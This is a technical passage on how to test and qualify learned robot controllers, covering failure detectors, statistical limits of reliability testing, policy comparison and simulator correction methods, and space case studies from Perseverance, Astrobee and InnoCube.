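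The team then made 78 runs on the physical robot, 63 of them with problems such as a push, an unexpected load or a failed motor. The detector caught 89% of the problems and raised fewer false alarms than the alternatives that were fast enough for the same job. This is a strong result for such a complicated machine, but 15 normal runs are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. In simulation, where the team fixed the false-alarm rate at 0.5% of runs, the detector caught 67% to 75% of problems, depending on the task.

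A policy can handle some unfamiliar inputs safely and still fail on familiar ones. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) therefore treats novelty detection as incomplete and predicts violations of the safety property instead. Other detectors estimate whether the robot is failing at its current task. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) monitors signals inside π0.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into arm movements. On a real arm, the best of the monitors chosen in advance detected 8 of 11 failures in a stove task, with one false alarm. The study's main monitors did not clearly outperform chance.

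Developers often set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, which limits the rate of false alarms but not of missed failures. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) explains that a new successful run stays below the threshold with probability 1 − α. A detector that never raised an alarm would also satisfy this guarantee.

False alarms can outnumber correct ones even when the detector is good. Suppose a policy fails in 10 of 1,000 runs, and the detector catches 89% of failures but also raises an alarm in 5% of successful runs. The detector then raises about 9 correct alarms and 50 false ones. If five in six alarms are false, operators may start to ignore all of them.

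### Whether the warning comes in time

A high detection rate can include warnings that come too late. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) counts a failure as detected if the alarm comes at any point during the failed run, and reports the detection time separately. For a safety argument, the alarm has to come while the fallback can still work. *RESCUE* (2026) describes PREFAIL, a method that identifies the latest useful moment to intervene when a robot lifts and places objects.

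The inspection robot travels 1.6 m while stopping from top speed, so if the policy fails and drives it at top speed towards a shelf 2.6 m away, the detector has 0.5 s to raise the alarm. A detector that needs a second of strange movement before it responds would be too late to prevent a collision.

In the stove task, the alarm came a median of 2 s before the operator stopped the arm. The operator usually stopped it about 2 s after the attempt had gone wrong, so the alarm came at roughly the moment of failure. It could keep the arm from making matters worse, but it would be too late to prevent harm that the failure itself caused. A 2 s lead would not prevent that harm even with the inspection robot's brake, which needs only 1.3 s.

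Some detectors are designed to warn earlier. *ActProbe* (2026) uses only the policy's commands, including how well each short batch of planned movements agrees with the previous one, and raises alerts before a failure becomes visible. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which includes six tasks on real robots, combines two scores. One catches many failures, including dangerous ones, but relies on erratic movement. The other does not rely on it, so it can respond earlier.

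Falling humanoids leave even less time. The fall predictor in *SafeFall* (2025) gives 410 ms of warning before impact, with false alarms in fewer than 0.1% of stable states. The system uses this time to protect the robot as it falls, which does not protect a person standing beside it. Another version of the predictor gave 1.22 s of warning, but with a false-alarm rate of 4.1%. At 50 checks a second, even a rate of 0.06% would mean almost two false alarms a minute if they were spread evenly.

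The whole chain from warning to recovery is also hard to test on hardware. *Standing Tall* (2025) ran its fall predictor on a physical two-legged robot but reported recovery rates only for simulation, because the team could not easily reproduce the same fault many times on the real robot.

These detectors could reduce damage and unnecessary failures, but they are not reliable enough to act as the safety function. A detector that misses 11% of problems falls far short of the reliability target for the inspection robot's brake, and an early alarm helps only if a working fallback is available. The developer can use the alarm to slow the robot or call an operator, and keep the separate distance check that triggers the brake regardless of the detector's prediction.

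## Testing a policy and estimating how often it fails

A developer who cannot prove that a policy is safe can run the robot many times and count the failures. The count is useful even if the robot has a monitor, because it indicates how often the policy will depend on the monitor and the brake.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose every run fails independently with probability p. The chance of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, a policy that fails at rate p or worse would seldom produce such a record, so the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

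n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

The claim needs 299 runs without a failure for p = 1%, and 2,995 for p = 0.1%. When p is small, the number of runs needed is close to 3/p.

Most studies of robot policies use far fewer runs. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) gives 20 to 40 trials as typical. Twenty runs without a failure support only the claim that the policy fails less than 14% of the time.

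If one trial fails, the developer needs considerably more trials to support the same claim, because the calculation must include the chance of exactly one failure as well as the chance of none. The condition becomes (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Test with no failures | Test with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% per run | 59 runs | 93 runs |
| Under 1% per run | 299 runs | 473 runs |
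| Under 0.1% per run | 2,995 runs | 4,742 runs |
| Under one in a million per hour | 3.0 million hours | 4.7 million hours |

The columns assume that the developer chose the number of runs beforehand. Suppose a developer plans 299 runs, sees one failure, and decides to continue to 473. A policy that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 5.0% chance of passing in the first 299 runs and a further 2.6% chance of passing after the extension. The risk of accepting it is therefore 7.6%, although the developer would still report 95% confidence.

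### Testing for a PL d failure rate

The failure rate in the last row of the table is the upper limit of PL d, the level chosen for the inspection robot's safety function. One robot running continuously would take 342 years to complete three million hours. A hundred robots would take 3.4 years, and the developer would probably change the software in that time.

A test rig can speed this up by presenting only the relevant situations. If the robot has to brake for a person four times an hour, one failure per million hours is one per 4 million encounters, and demonstrating that rate takes 12 million encounters without a failure. A rig that stages one encounter every 10 s would finish in 3.8 years. It would miss faults that depend on elapsed time, such as a clock that overflows after 50 days.

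In 1993, two papers argued that testing cannot show that the most critical software meets its required failure rate. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. One copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing, and 10,000 copies would still take 114 years to produce a first failure. They used the term "ultrareliability" for failure rates below one in ten million per hour. PL d allows higher rates than that, so their argument applies to the inspection robot only in a weaker form. A fleet of 1,000 robots could complete the test in about four months if nobody altered the software, but few developers have such a fleet before the product is on sale.

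Finding and fixing faults during testing does not shorten the test much. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports on a command and control system from its 40th failure to its 130th. Total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them removes less risk.

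### Prior evidence and redundancy

One reply is that nobody judges a system by its tests alone. Littlewood and Strigini examined this argument using Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it from the data. If the observer starts with no useful knowledge and the system runs for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). For this observer, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has a 50% chance of failing in the next 1,000.

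A strong prior belief improves the result, but the result then comes almost entirely from that belief. In one version of the calculation, an observer initially expects a median of 1,000,000 hours to the next failure, and 1,000 hours without failure raise the median to only 1,001,000. The prior belief therefore needs its own evidence, such as the developer's history. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if the developer's last n products all met the target, and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, which generously assumes that the new product resembles the old ones.

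Redundancy might also avoid the need for a very long test of the whole system. Butler and Finelli worked through an example in which three separately written programs vote once a second and each gives a wrong answer once in a million executions. The system fails about once in 100 million hours if the programs fail independently, but its chance of failure could be as high as about 1% per hour if they tend to fail together. Measuring how often the programs fail together requires the same long test.

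There is good evidence against assuming that different versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident errors than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini attribute part of this to the inputs, because a case that one programmer gets wrong is likely to be hard for another. Two policies trained on the same recordings would probably share weaknesses for a similar reason.

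In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They pointed to designs that combine a complex channel with one simple enough to be perfect, meaning free of design faults. Suppose the inspection robot's policy makes a dangerous request in one encounter in 1,000, and the evidence supports a 1% chance that the brake's logic contains any fault. The chance that both fail in a given encounter is then at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. Multiplying is reasonable here because whether the logic has a fault does not depend on the encounter. This argument is better than assuming that two imperfect programs fail independently, and a proof of the logic is direct evidence for the 1%. The calculation leaves out worn brake pads and failed scanners, whose rates the developer has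 to add.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, recommends probabilistic testing of software but also says that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

### Planning the trials

The bounds hold only for the conditions from which the developer drew the runs. Suppose the inspection robot's policy fails in 4% of encounters at blind corners and in 0.1% elsewhere. If corners make up a fifth of encounters in the factory, the overall failure rate is 0.88%. A test team that stages only 2% of its encounters at corners would measure about 0.18%. The team should write down how often each condition occurs in the factory, then draw test cases at random in those proportions, or it can test corners more heavily and weight the results by the same proportions.

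It is hard to guess which conditions will affect a policy's performance. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) took policies trained on demonstrations for five simulated tasks and changed the colours of objects or surroundings. Performance fell sharply in two tasks and hardly changed in the other three.

Vincent and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. It succeeded in 4 of 50 runs when another red object was on the table, and in 38 of 50 when the other objects were different colours. The lower bounds on the success rate, at 95% confidence, were 3.5% and 64.1%. A user who required a 60% success rate could therefore accept the arm only in the second setting. They advise writing the test plan before the first run, including the number of runs and the rule for choosing starting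 conditions. Even a sunset during the test is enough to invalidate the results, because later runs then come from a different distribution than earlier ones.

The plan should also define failure precisely and keep the scorer from knowing which policy is running. An operator who expects the new version to do better may reset the scene more carefully for it or score unclear outcomes in its favour. The hardware tests in *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) show how to avoid this, because the operator did not know which policy was running. For each starting arrangement, the team ran every policy in random order before moving to the next, which also spread changes in lighting, wear and the operator's attention about equally among the policies.

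### Comparing two policies

Small tests often make equally good policies look different. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that the difference between success rates of 60% and 70% over 20 trials may be only noise. If two identical policies had a true success rate of 65%, their measured rates would differ by at least 10 percentage points in about six of every ten comparisons with 20 trials per policy.

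Sequential tests let the evaluator look at the results as they arrive without raising the risk of a false conclusion. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) describes one called STEP. The evaluator sets the maximum number of trials and the acceptable error rate in advance. After each pair of trials, the evaluator uses a precomputed table to decide whether to choose the new policy, choose the old one, or continue testing.

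On a towel-folding task, an early version of a policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and a later version in 92%. STEP detected the difference after 19 to 23 trials of each, depending on the maximum number of trials set beforehand. Smaller differences take many more trials to detect. Two policies placed a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of trials, and STEP's comparison of them was still inconclusive after 100 trials each.

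A newer method, N-SCORE, uses partial credit as well as success and failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, in effect have the evaluator place a series of bets that the new policy will score higher. The stake starts at 1, and each pair of trials multiplies it by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ and r₀ are the new and old policies' scores between 0 and 1, and ξ is the fraction at risk, chosen from earlier trials only. If the new policy is no better, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the evaluator can stop and declare an improvement when it does. With ξ = 0.5 and scores of 1 and 0.5 in every pair, the stake grows by a quarter each time and passes 20 after 14 pairs. On existing records of more than 4,500 hardware runs and 2,000 simulated ones, the method needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests of fixed size.

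These savings help developers choose between policies, but comparing how often policies cause rare collisions still takes an impractical number of runs. With a standard fixed-size test, a developer would need about 18,500 runs of each policy for an 80% chance of detecting that one collides in 0.2% of runs and the other in 0.1%. Scoring each run by the robot's smallest distance to a person would provide more information, provided that near misses have the same causes as collisions.

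### Correcting a simulator with real runs

A simulator can run thousands of trials overnight, but the simulation gap makes their average score an unreliable estimate of the real robot's performance. Badithela and colleagues correct this average with a method called SureSim. They run some cases both in reality and in simulation, measure the average difference between the two scores, and add that difference to the average from a much larger set of simulations.

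For example, suppose 1,000 simulated runs have an average score of 0.80. The developer runs 60 further cases both in simulation and on the real robot, and the average scores are 0.78 and 0.66. Adding the correction of −0.12 to 0.80 gives an estimate of 0.68 for the real robot. The simulations reduce uncertainty only if the difference between paired scores varies less than the real scores do. If real and simulated scores have equal variance σ² and correlation ρ, the difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), so ρ must exceed 0.5.

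The experiments show the same pattern. Badithela and colleagues compared 60 paired tests with and without additional simulations for a robot arm that picks up objects.

| Policy and conditions | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one task | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General policy, three starting positions | About −0.05 | None |

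The last two rows involve the same robot, policy and simulator, but removing one difficult starting position made the simulator useless for predicting which real trials would go well. A developer therefore has to measure the correlation for each new test rather than rely on an earlier measurement. The guarantee also assumes that all the objects come from one population. In these experiments, the real objects were mostly toy kitchen items, while the extra simulated ones came from an online library that the team filtered for similarity.

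The method improves estimates of average performance much more than estimates of rare failures. If none of the 60 real runs ends in a collision, the real collision rate could still be almost 5%. The pairs also cannot show how well the simulator predicts real collisions, because they contain none.

Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that as testing becomes cheaper, doubts about the test equipment and the rule for judging results matter more. This applies to fast simulation. If the inspection robot's simulator models the robot as a circle, for instance, it will never record the rear corner striking a worker's leg, however many runs it completes.

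### Searching for failures

Most runs in a random simulation are uneventful, so adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that makes the controller fail. At each time step, a search program chooses the disturbances, such as the error in a scanner reading or a change in a pedestrian's speed. It receives a large reward for causing a collision, or a penalty that grows with the distance by which the robot avoided one. It also receives a penalty for improbable disturbances, usually based on the logarithm of their probability. Over many runs, the program learns which disturbances earn the highest total reward.

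The penalty for improbability steers the search towards failures that are likely enough to matter. Ten consecutive scanner misses, each with a chance of one in 100, would cause a collision, but their combined probability would be 10⁻²⁰ if they were independent. A pedestrian who pauses at the end of a shelf (one in 50) and steps out just as the robot accelerates (one in 20) has a probability of one in 1,000. The search would favour the second case, which an engineer can address.

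If the search produces 400 collisions in 10,000 runs, that does not mean the collision rate is 4%, because the program chose disturbances to cause collisions. A search that finds no failures may have missed the disturbances that cause them. The developer can use each failure to repair the controller or correct the envelope, but needs a different method to estimate how often the controller will fail.

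### Estimating a rare event

Importance sampling makes rare conditions common in simulation and then reduces the weight of each result to compensate. Suppose the inspection robot's policy has trouble only when the floor is wet and someone steps out from a blind corner. The two conditions are independent and each occurs in one run in 1,000, so they occur together in one run in a million. Ordinary simulation would almost never produce the combination.

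The developer instead makes each condition occur in half the runs. Each run with both then has a weight of (0.001/0.5)², or 4 in a million. In 10,000 runs, about 2,500 have both conditions. If 500 of those end in a collision, the estimated rate is

500 × 0.000004 / 10,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per run,

or one collision in 5 million runs. The 95% interval is about 1.8 to 2.2 × 10⁻⁷. Ordinary simulation would need some 2.6 billion runs to be as precise.

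That precision depends on having identified the right conditions. A run with a wet floor but no pedestrian from the corner has a weight of about 0.004. If one such run had also ended in a collision, it would have tripled the estimate. When one result can change the estimate that much, the interval around it is unreliable. Failure search can help by showing which conditions to sample more often.

The estimate also depends on the assumed frequencies. If wet floors and people stepping out each occur in one run in 300, the collision rate is 11 times higher than estimated, and more simulation will not reveal the mistake. Badithela and colleagues note that developers of self-driving cars have used importance sampling to estimate safety, but that the resulting guarantees can be biased because real conditions are hard to model. For a factory robot, the developer can at least log how often each condition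 occurs on site.

### How test records mislead

Correlated runs provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. Suppose the inspection robot completes 30 encounters without a failure on each of ten days, and the developer claims a failure rate under 1% from the total of 300. If the light or the calibration on a given day largely determines the outcome of every encounter, the record is closer to ten independent runs, which support only a claim of under 26%. Continuous operation creates the same problem. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a set of simulated factory tasks, each job starts from the state the previous job left behind, so the analysis must either treat the whole run as the statistical unit or account for the dependence between jobs.

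A test also loses its value when the developer uses it to choose the policy. Fifty-nine runs without a failure support a failure rate under 5%. But if a developer trains 20 versions that each fail 5% of the time and runs each one 59 times, there is a 63% chance that at least one will complete every run without failing. The developer should select a version on one set of cases and then test it on cases that were not used for training or selection.

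Evidence from testing a policy does not automatically apply after the policy is changed. If a policy fails once in 3,000 runs and the developer retrains it to fix that failure, the other 2,999 runs are tests of the old policy. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can increase unreliability without limit, and that only a long period of further operation without failures can give confidence in a repair. A developer who can prove that the change affects only certain situations can argue for keeping the evidence about the others, but such a proof is rarely available for a retrained network.

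The headline figure may also measure the wrong thing. In Badithela and colleagues' tests, the score for a real run rises from 0 for no grasp to 1 for placing the object correctly, with no deduction for hitting something on the way. That is reasonable for a study of skill but not for a safety claim. Suppose the inspection robot takes the right photograph in 950 of 1,000 runs, and touches a person in two of the successful runs and one of the failed runs. Its task failure rate is 5%, while its measured contact rate is 0.3%, with an upper bound of about 0.8%. If a developer raised the success rate to 99% by making the robot drive closer to people, the contact rate could rise too.

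## How space and field robots have been qualified

Space teams cannot test a controller thousands of times on Mars or in orbit before relying on it, and may get only a few minutes of trial there. They have made up for this mainly by limiting what the controller can do and by keeping an older method, which engineers can analyse, ready to check it or take over. Teams working on field robots, such as walking machines and excavators, can test more often, but people may be beside the robots, and some of the robots cannot always stop safely.

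### From Sojourner to Perseverance

Sojourner, which landed on Mars in 1997, came from the same line of prototypes as Rocky III. Operators on Earth sent it waypoints, and simple behaviours steered it between them. It stopped about every 6.5 cm, projected laser stripes onto the ground and photographed them. If the stripes revealed a rock or a drop, it turned until the way was clear and drove past. At about 1 cm/s it needed almost no braking distance, and it could wait a day for new instructions.

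The next three rovers, Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity, used a path planner called GESTALT. It treats the rover as a point and enlarges every obstacle by the rover's radius, so the rover is safe as long as the point stays outside the enlarged obstacles. This method is simple, but the rover can never straddle a rock, even one that would pass easily under its belly. *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (Otsu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) reports that GESTALT often finds no path where rocks cover 10% of the ground. In Jezero Crater, where the Perseverance rover later landed, rocks cover up to 15–20%.

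Otsu and colleagues therefore designed a less cautious check, Approximate Clearance Evaluation (ACE). Calculating exactly how six wheels on a jointed suspension will settle on rough ground takes too long on a spacecraft computer, so ACE calculates the worst case. At each position along a path, it draws a box for each wheel around all the places that wheel could touch the ground, and finds the highest and lowest terrain in the box. It then works out the extremes of tilt, suspension angle and ground clearance that those heights allow, which means trying eight combinations of high and low for the three wheels on one side. The path passes only if the worst case is acceptable at every position.

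A simplified rover with one front and one rear wheel, 2 m apart, shows how this works. The middle of its belly is 60 cm above the wheels' points of contact. If the ground is 0 to 20 cm high in the front wheel's box and 0 to 10 cm high in the rear wheel's box, the rover can tilt up by at most 5.7° or down by at most 2.9°. Its belly is lowest when both wheels stand at 0, so a 35 cm rock under the middle leaves at least 25 cm of clearance. If the rule requires 20 cm, the path passes. A 45 cm rock leaves only 15 cm in the worst case, so the path fails, even if both wheels would actually stand at 10 cm and leave 25 cm.

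When the check rejects a safe path, the rover has to take a detour. Otsu and colleagues accept this mistake, but not the passing of an unsafe path, because nobody can repair a damaged rover on Mars. The guarantee still depends on the terrain map. If the cameras measure a rock as 10 cm lower than it is, or a wheel sinks into sand, the true clearance can fall outside the calculated bounds. Otsu and colleagues say that the wheel heights may need an allowance for such effects.

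### How Perseverance uses the check

Perseverance's planner, Enhanced AutoNav (ENav), builds a height map from stereo images. It then considers about 1,700 short paths, typically reaching 6 m from the rover (Robotics Center, *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars*, 2026). ENav ranks these paths by travel time and roughness and runs ACE on the best ones first. It stops searching once it has found a safe path and has run ACE a set number of times.

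If no path passes, the rover waits, and operators may have to drive it past the difficult ground by hand. This fallback is slow but acceptable, because a stationary rover is rarely in danger.

The planner has worked well enough for the mission to rely on it heavily. In a campaign that began in March 2022, Perseverance drove over 5 km in 24 drives, and its own software planned 94.8% of the distance. By 2023, NASA had recorded a drive of 699.9 m without human review, on fairly flat ground. These distances show that the planner is useful but are weak evidence about rare accidents. By the rule of three, which divides three by the distance tested, 5 km without a serious accident supports only a claim of fewer than 0.6 such accidents per kilometre. The case for the rover's safety depends much more on ACE's worst-case calculation.

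That calculation covers only the hazards written into it. Early in Curiosity's mission, small pointed rocks began to make holes in the wheels, and the rover's automatic navigation did not avoid them. A small sharp rock leaves plenty of clearance under the belly and barely tilts the rover, so a clearance check would not reject it. In JPL's *NASA's Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover Takes the Wheel*, an engineer gives wheel wear as the reason Curiosity could not use the function. For Perseverance, the engineers made the wheels slightly larger and narrower and doubled the treads from 24 to 48. Removing the hazard by changing the hardware was probably easier to justify than detecting every sharp stone.

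### A learned ranking in front of the check

ENav's ranking leaves out most of the factors that determine whether ACE will accept a path, so on rocky ground the planner can spend its time checking one path after another that ACE rejects. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (Abcouwer, Daftry et al., 2020) tests two remedies: a hand-written formula that penalises steep gradients in the height map, and a neural network that predicts which areas ACE will reject. Either one changes the order in which the planner checks paths, but ACE still determines whether the rover may drive them.

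Daftry, Abcouwer and colleagues developed the learned version further in *MLNav* (2022). They generated 12,000 height maps from simulated terrain and ran ACE on each map for eight directions of travel. They trained the network to reproduce the results, and it agreed with ACE on 95.1% of the data held back for validation. The planner runs the network once on the whole map and looks up the predicted risk along each path.

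The remaining 5% of wrong predictions are tolerable only because the rover cannot drive a path that ACE has not passed. An optimistic mistake wastes one ACE calculation, and a pessimistic one may push a good path down the list, so the rover may miss it.

| Simulated test | ENav's ranking | Learned ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Success on easy terrain | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Success on difficult terrain | 69.9% | 72.5% |
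| ACE checks on easy terrain | 275 | 262 |
| ACE checks on difficult terrain | 377 | 283 |

The gain in the table is modest. With different settings for both planners, the learned ranking cut the checks on difficult terrain from 216 to 90 but barely changed the success rate, from 69.0% to 69.3%. On terrain maps that Perseverance recorded on Mars, Daftry and colleagues report a tenfold reduction in checks, although the network had never trained on Martian data. The small loss on easy terrain shows that a safe design can still get worse at its task.

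All these tests were simulations, although the simulator ran the rover's actual planning software. The arrangement is still one of the easiest ways to justify a learned component. After retraining the network, a developer must measure the planner's speed and success rate again, but the argument about clearance stays the same as long as the network cannot change the terrain map or skip the check.

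NASA has since followed a similar sequence with a much larger model. According to Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days*, Perseverance followed waypoints produced by generative AI, and JPL tested the instructions before sending them to the rover. JPL runs this check on Earth, where engineers have far more time and computing power than the rover does.

### Astrobee inside the space station

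On 27 May 2025, a learned policy controlled the motion of a free-flying robot in space. Its developers at the US Naval Research Laboratory knew of no earlier case. The robot was one of NASA's Astrobees, 30.5 cm cubes that fly inside the International Space Station using electric fans. The policy replaced only the software that calculates force and torque. NASA's existing software still estimated the robot's position and divided the commands among the fans.

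Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025) describe the network and its training in *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*. The network has two hidden layers of 64 units, because it had to fit into less than 1 MB of memory. Its inputs are the robot's velocities and its errors in position and orientation. The reward rises as the robot approaches its goal and falls if it moves fast.

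The team trained the policy in 10,000 simulated environments at once, using a curriculum of 22 levels. At the first level, the goal was always 0.5 m away and the robot did not have to turn. Later levels varied the goal's position by up to 1.5 m, varied its orientation, and changed the robot's mass by up to 1.5 kg from its normal 9.1 kg. The team varied the mass because it did not know whether the robot would be carrying a payload when it ran the policy.

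In simulation, the policy that later flew reached its goal in 92% of cases, compared with about 10% for a policy trained without the curriculum. A case counted as a success if the robot ended within 0.1 m and 20° of the goal, the limits that NASA's software uses. These limits are wide for this robot, since 0.1 m is a third of its width. The 92% success rate is also low for a controller about to fly. If it applied independently to each of eight manoeuvres, the chance of completing all eight would be about 51%. The true chance was probably higher, because the flight manoeuvres were mostly simpler than the random simulated ones.

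The team next ran the policy in NASA's own simulator and then on an identical robot on the ground. That robot floated on air bearings over a granite table 2 m square, which let it slide in two directions and turn about one axis. It moved 0.3 m as commanded and stayed within the limits, though with some sideways drift and unwanted rotation. It also undocked with and without an arm attached. The robot could not move in the other three degrees of freedom on the table, so the first complete test on hardware took place in orbit.

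*Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports the flight, in which the robot attempted eight manoeuvres in the roughly seven minutes available. It undocked, turned 20° each way, moved 0.5 m and flew to a point in front of its dock. The first docking attempt then failed. The robot's error detection found that the position error had exceeded the limit set for the policy and automatically switched to the classical controller, which held the robot in place. An operator started a second attempt, and the robot docked while its signal to the ground was lost.

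This is a good example of the Simplex arrangement working in space, because the fallback took over when needed and kept the robot from drifting. Chapin and colleagues could not establish the cause of the failure, but they suspect that movement of the station upset the robot's estimate of its position. If so, the fallback relied on the same faulty estimate as the policy. The monitor detected this error because it was large, but a slow drift in the estimate might have stayed below the limit, and then neither controller would have responded.

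The classical controller also followed commands more accurately. In simulation it ended the undocking manoeuvre closer to the goal and barely rotated, whereas the policy overshot slightly and turned noticeably off its heading. On the station the policy undershot the 0.5 m target but stayed within the limits. Chapin and colleagues compared this flight with an ideal simulated run of the classical controller, so the results reflect differences between simulation and flight as well as between the controllers.

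The laboratory's press article, *Reinforcement Learning is Making a Buzz in Space* (Winget, 2025), describes the trial more favourably than the team's own account. It reports a five-minute window in which the algorithms "performed flawlessly on their first attempt", while the team reports seven minutes and a failed docking. An assessor should ask for the technical report, which here also contains the most useful result, the failed docking, because a flawless trial would not have tested the fallback.

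### Pointing the InnoCube satellite

Five months later, a learned policy turned a whole satellite, the 4.2 kg InnoCube, which orbits the Earth at an altitude of about 520 km. InnoCube has three small flywheels called reaction wheels. When a motor speeds up a wheel in one direction, the satellite turns in the other. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) trained a network with three hidden layers of 64 units to command these wheels once a second.

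The team trained the controller entirely in simulation, varying the satellite's moments of inertia by up to 15% and adding sensor noise. They had measured the noise on a ground model of the satellite in a vacuum chamber, and increased it by a fifth to be cautious. After launch, they used telemetry to correct the simulated inertia and magnetic properties.

Before the first test, InnoCube's operators tightened the safety limits. An analysis of possible failures had found that a faulty controller could spin the satellite faster than 20° per second, which would strain its flexible antennas and interfere with communications and solar power. The team therefore added a monitor called the Safety Cage, which runs in parallel with the controller and limits the wheels' speed and torque. If the satellite exceeds a limit, the monitor disables the controller and stops sending commands to the actuators,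 and an operator must then reset the system. Shutting off control is safe for InnoCube because its solar panels collect enough power even while it tumbles.

A wheel with inertia J that speeds up from rest to a rate ω turns a stationary satellite of inertia I at Jω/I. The published values are J = 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ kg·m² for each wheel and I = 0.00985 kg·m² about the satellite's long axis. At the original wheel limit of 500 rpm, the satellite could reach 17° per second about that axis. The team later raised the limit to 700 rpm, which allows 24° per second. The wheel limit alone no longer guarantees that the satellite stays within its limit of 20° per second, so the separate check on its rotation becomes essential.

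On 30 October 2025, during a pass over the ground station, the policy brought the satellite to its target in 114 s. It then kept every axis within 0.66° for the 276 s that the team recorded. The team had trained this version without the new limit on rotation, so they trained it further with penalties for fast rotation and abrupt commands. In December they tested the new version on two lists of manoeuvres, in unattended sessions of at most 15 minutes, and ran the satellite's classical controller through the same lists.

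| December tests | Learned policy | Classical controller |
|---|---|---|
| Same turn repeated, settled within 1° | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Varied turns, settled within 1° | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Limit within which every turn settled | 1° | 2° |

Settling meant keeping all three axes within the limit for at least 15 s. The policy clearly did better on this measure, but the comparison was uneven. The engineers had tuned the classical controller by hand for a mission whose strictest pointing requirement was 17°, and did not retune it after launch, whereas the policy's reward favoured errors under about 1°. Djebko and colleagues present the comparison as a reference rather than a direct contest, and note that the classical controller's movements were smoother.

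The errors are also relative, because InnoCube has no star tracker and the team calculated its orientation by adding up the gyroscopes' readings. The controller used the same calculation. An uncorrected gyroscope bias of 0.02° per second, which is typical of the spread the team used in training for one axis, would turn the satellite 2.4° away from its intended direction after two minutes, while the telemetry showed almost no error. The results therefore show that the policy controls the measured angle well, but they do not show where the satellite was actually pointing.

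The satellite had several faults that the training did not include. A wheel could ignore commands for up to about 20 s after being switched on, and the wheels sometimes stuck near zero speed. Their speed sensors also produced false jumps of more than 150 rpm. In the repeated test, the policy took 66 s on average to settle, compared with 34 s in simulations of the same turns. It still settled every time, which is good evidence that varied training helped it tolerate these faults.

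### What a few minutes can establish

| | Astrobee | InnoCube |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Move, turn and dock inside the station | Turn to a set orientation |
| Time allowed | About 7 minutes | Up to 12 minutes live, later 15 minutes unattended |
| Fallback | Classical controller holds position | Actuators go idle |
| Trigger | Position error over a limit | Wheel or rotation limit exceeded |
| Result | One failure in eight, fallback worked | No failures in the 13 listed turns, fallback never triggered |

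If the attempts were independent, one failure in eight would show with 95% confidence only that the policy fails less than 47% of the time, and thirteen turns without a failure would show that it fails less than 21% of the time. Both figures are optimistic, because all the manoeuvres in a session shared the same temperature, hardware condition and software start.

Some faults take longer to appear than the trials lasted. InnoCube's wheels gradually build up momentum from outside disturbances, and removing it with the satellite's magnetic actuators takes more than 2,000 s. The first tests had to fit into ground-station passes of at most about 12 minutes, so the team flew only the part of the network that controls the wheels. A 900 s session is also too short to show the effects of wheel wear or of radiation corrupting the memory that holds the network's weights.

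The October test showed that a policy trained in simulation can control a real satellite within strict limits. That result is valuable, but it is narrower than the claim in the University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025) that AI "can be reliably applied in safety-critical space missions". Both teams acknowledge in their papers that formal verification remains to be done. Astrobee's network has only about 5,400 adjustable numbers, so size alone would not prevent a verifier from bounding its commands. Following the robot's full three-dimensional motion over many steps would be harder.

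### When there is no safe pause

InnoCube can tumble for hours while its operators study the telemetry, and Perseverance can stand still for days. Spacecraft can often wait like this unless they are close to something they might hit. If an emergency stop cuts power to the motors of a four-legged robot halfway up a staircase, however, its legs fold and it may slide down onto someone below. A 30 kg robot whose body drops half a metre releases about 150 joules.

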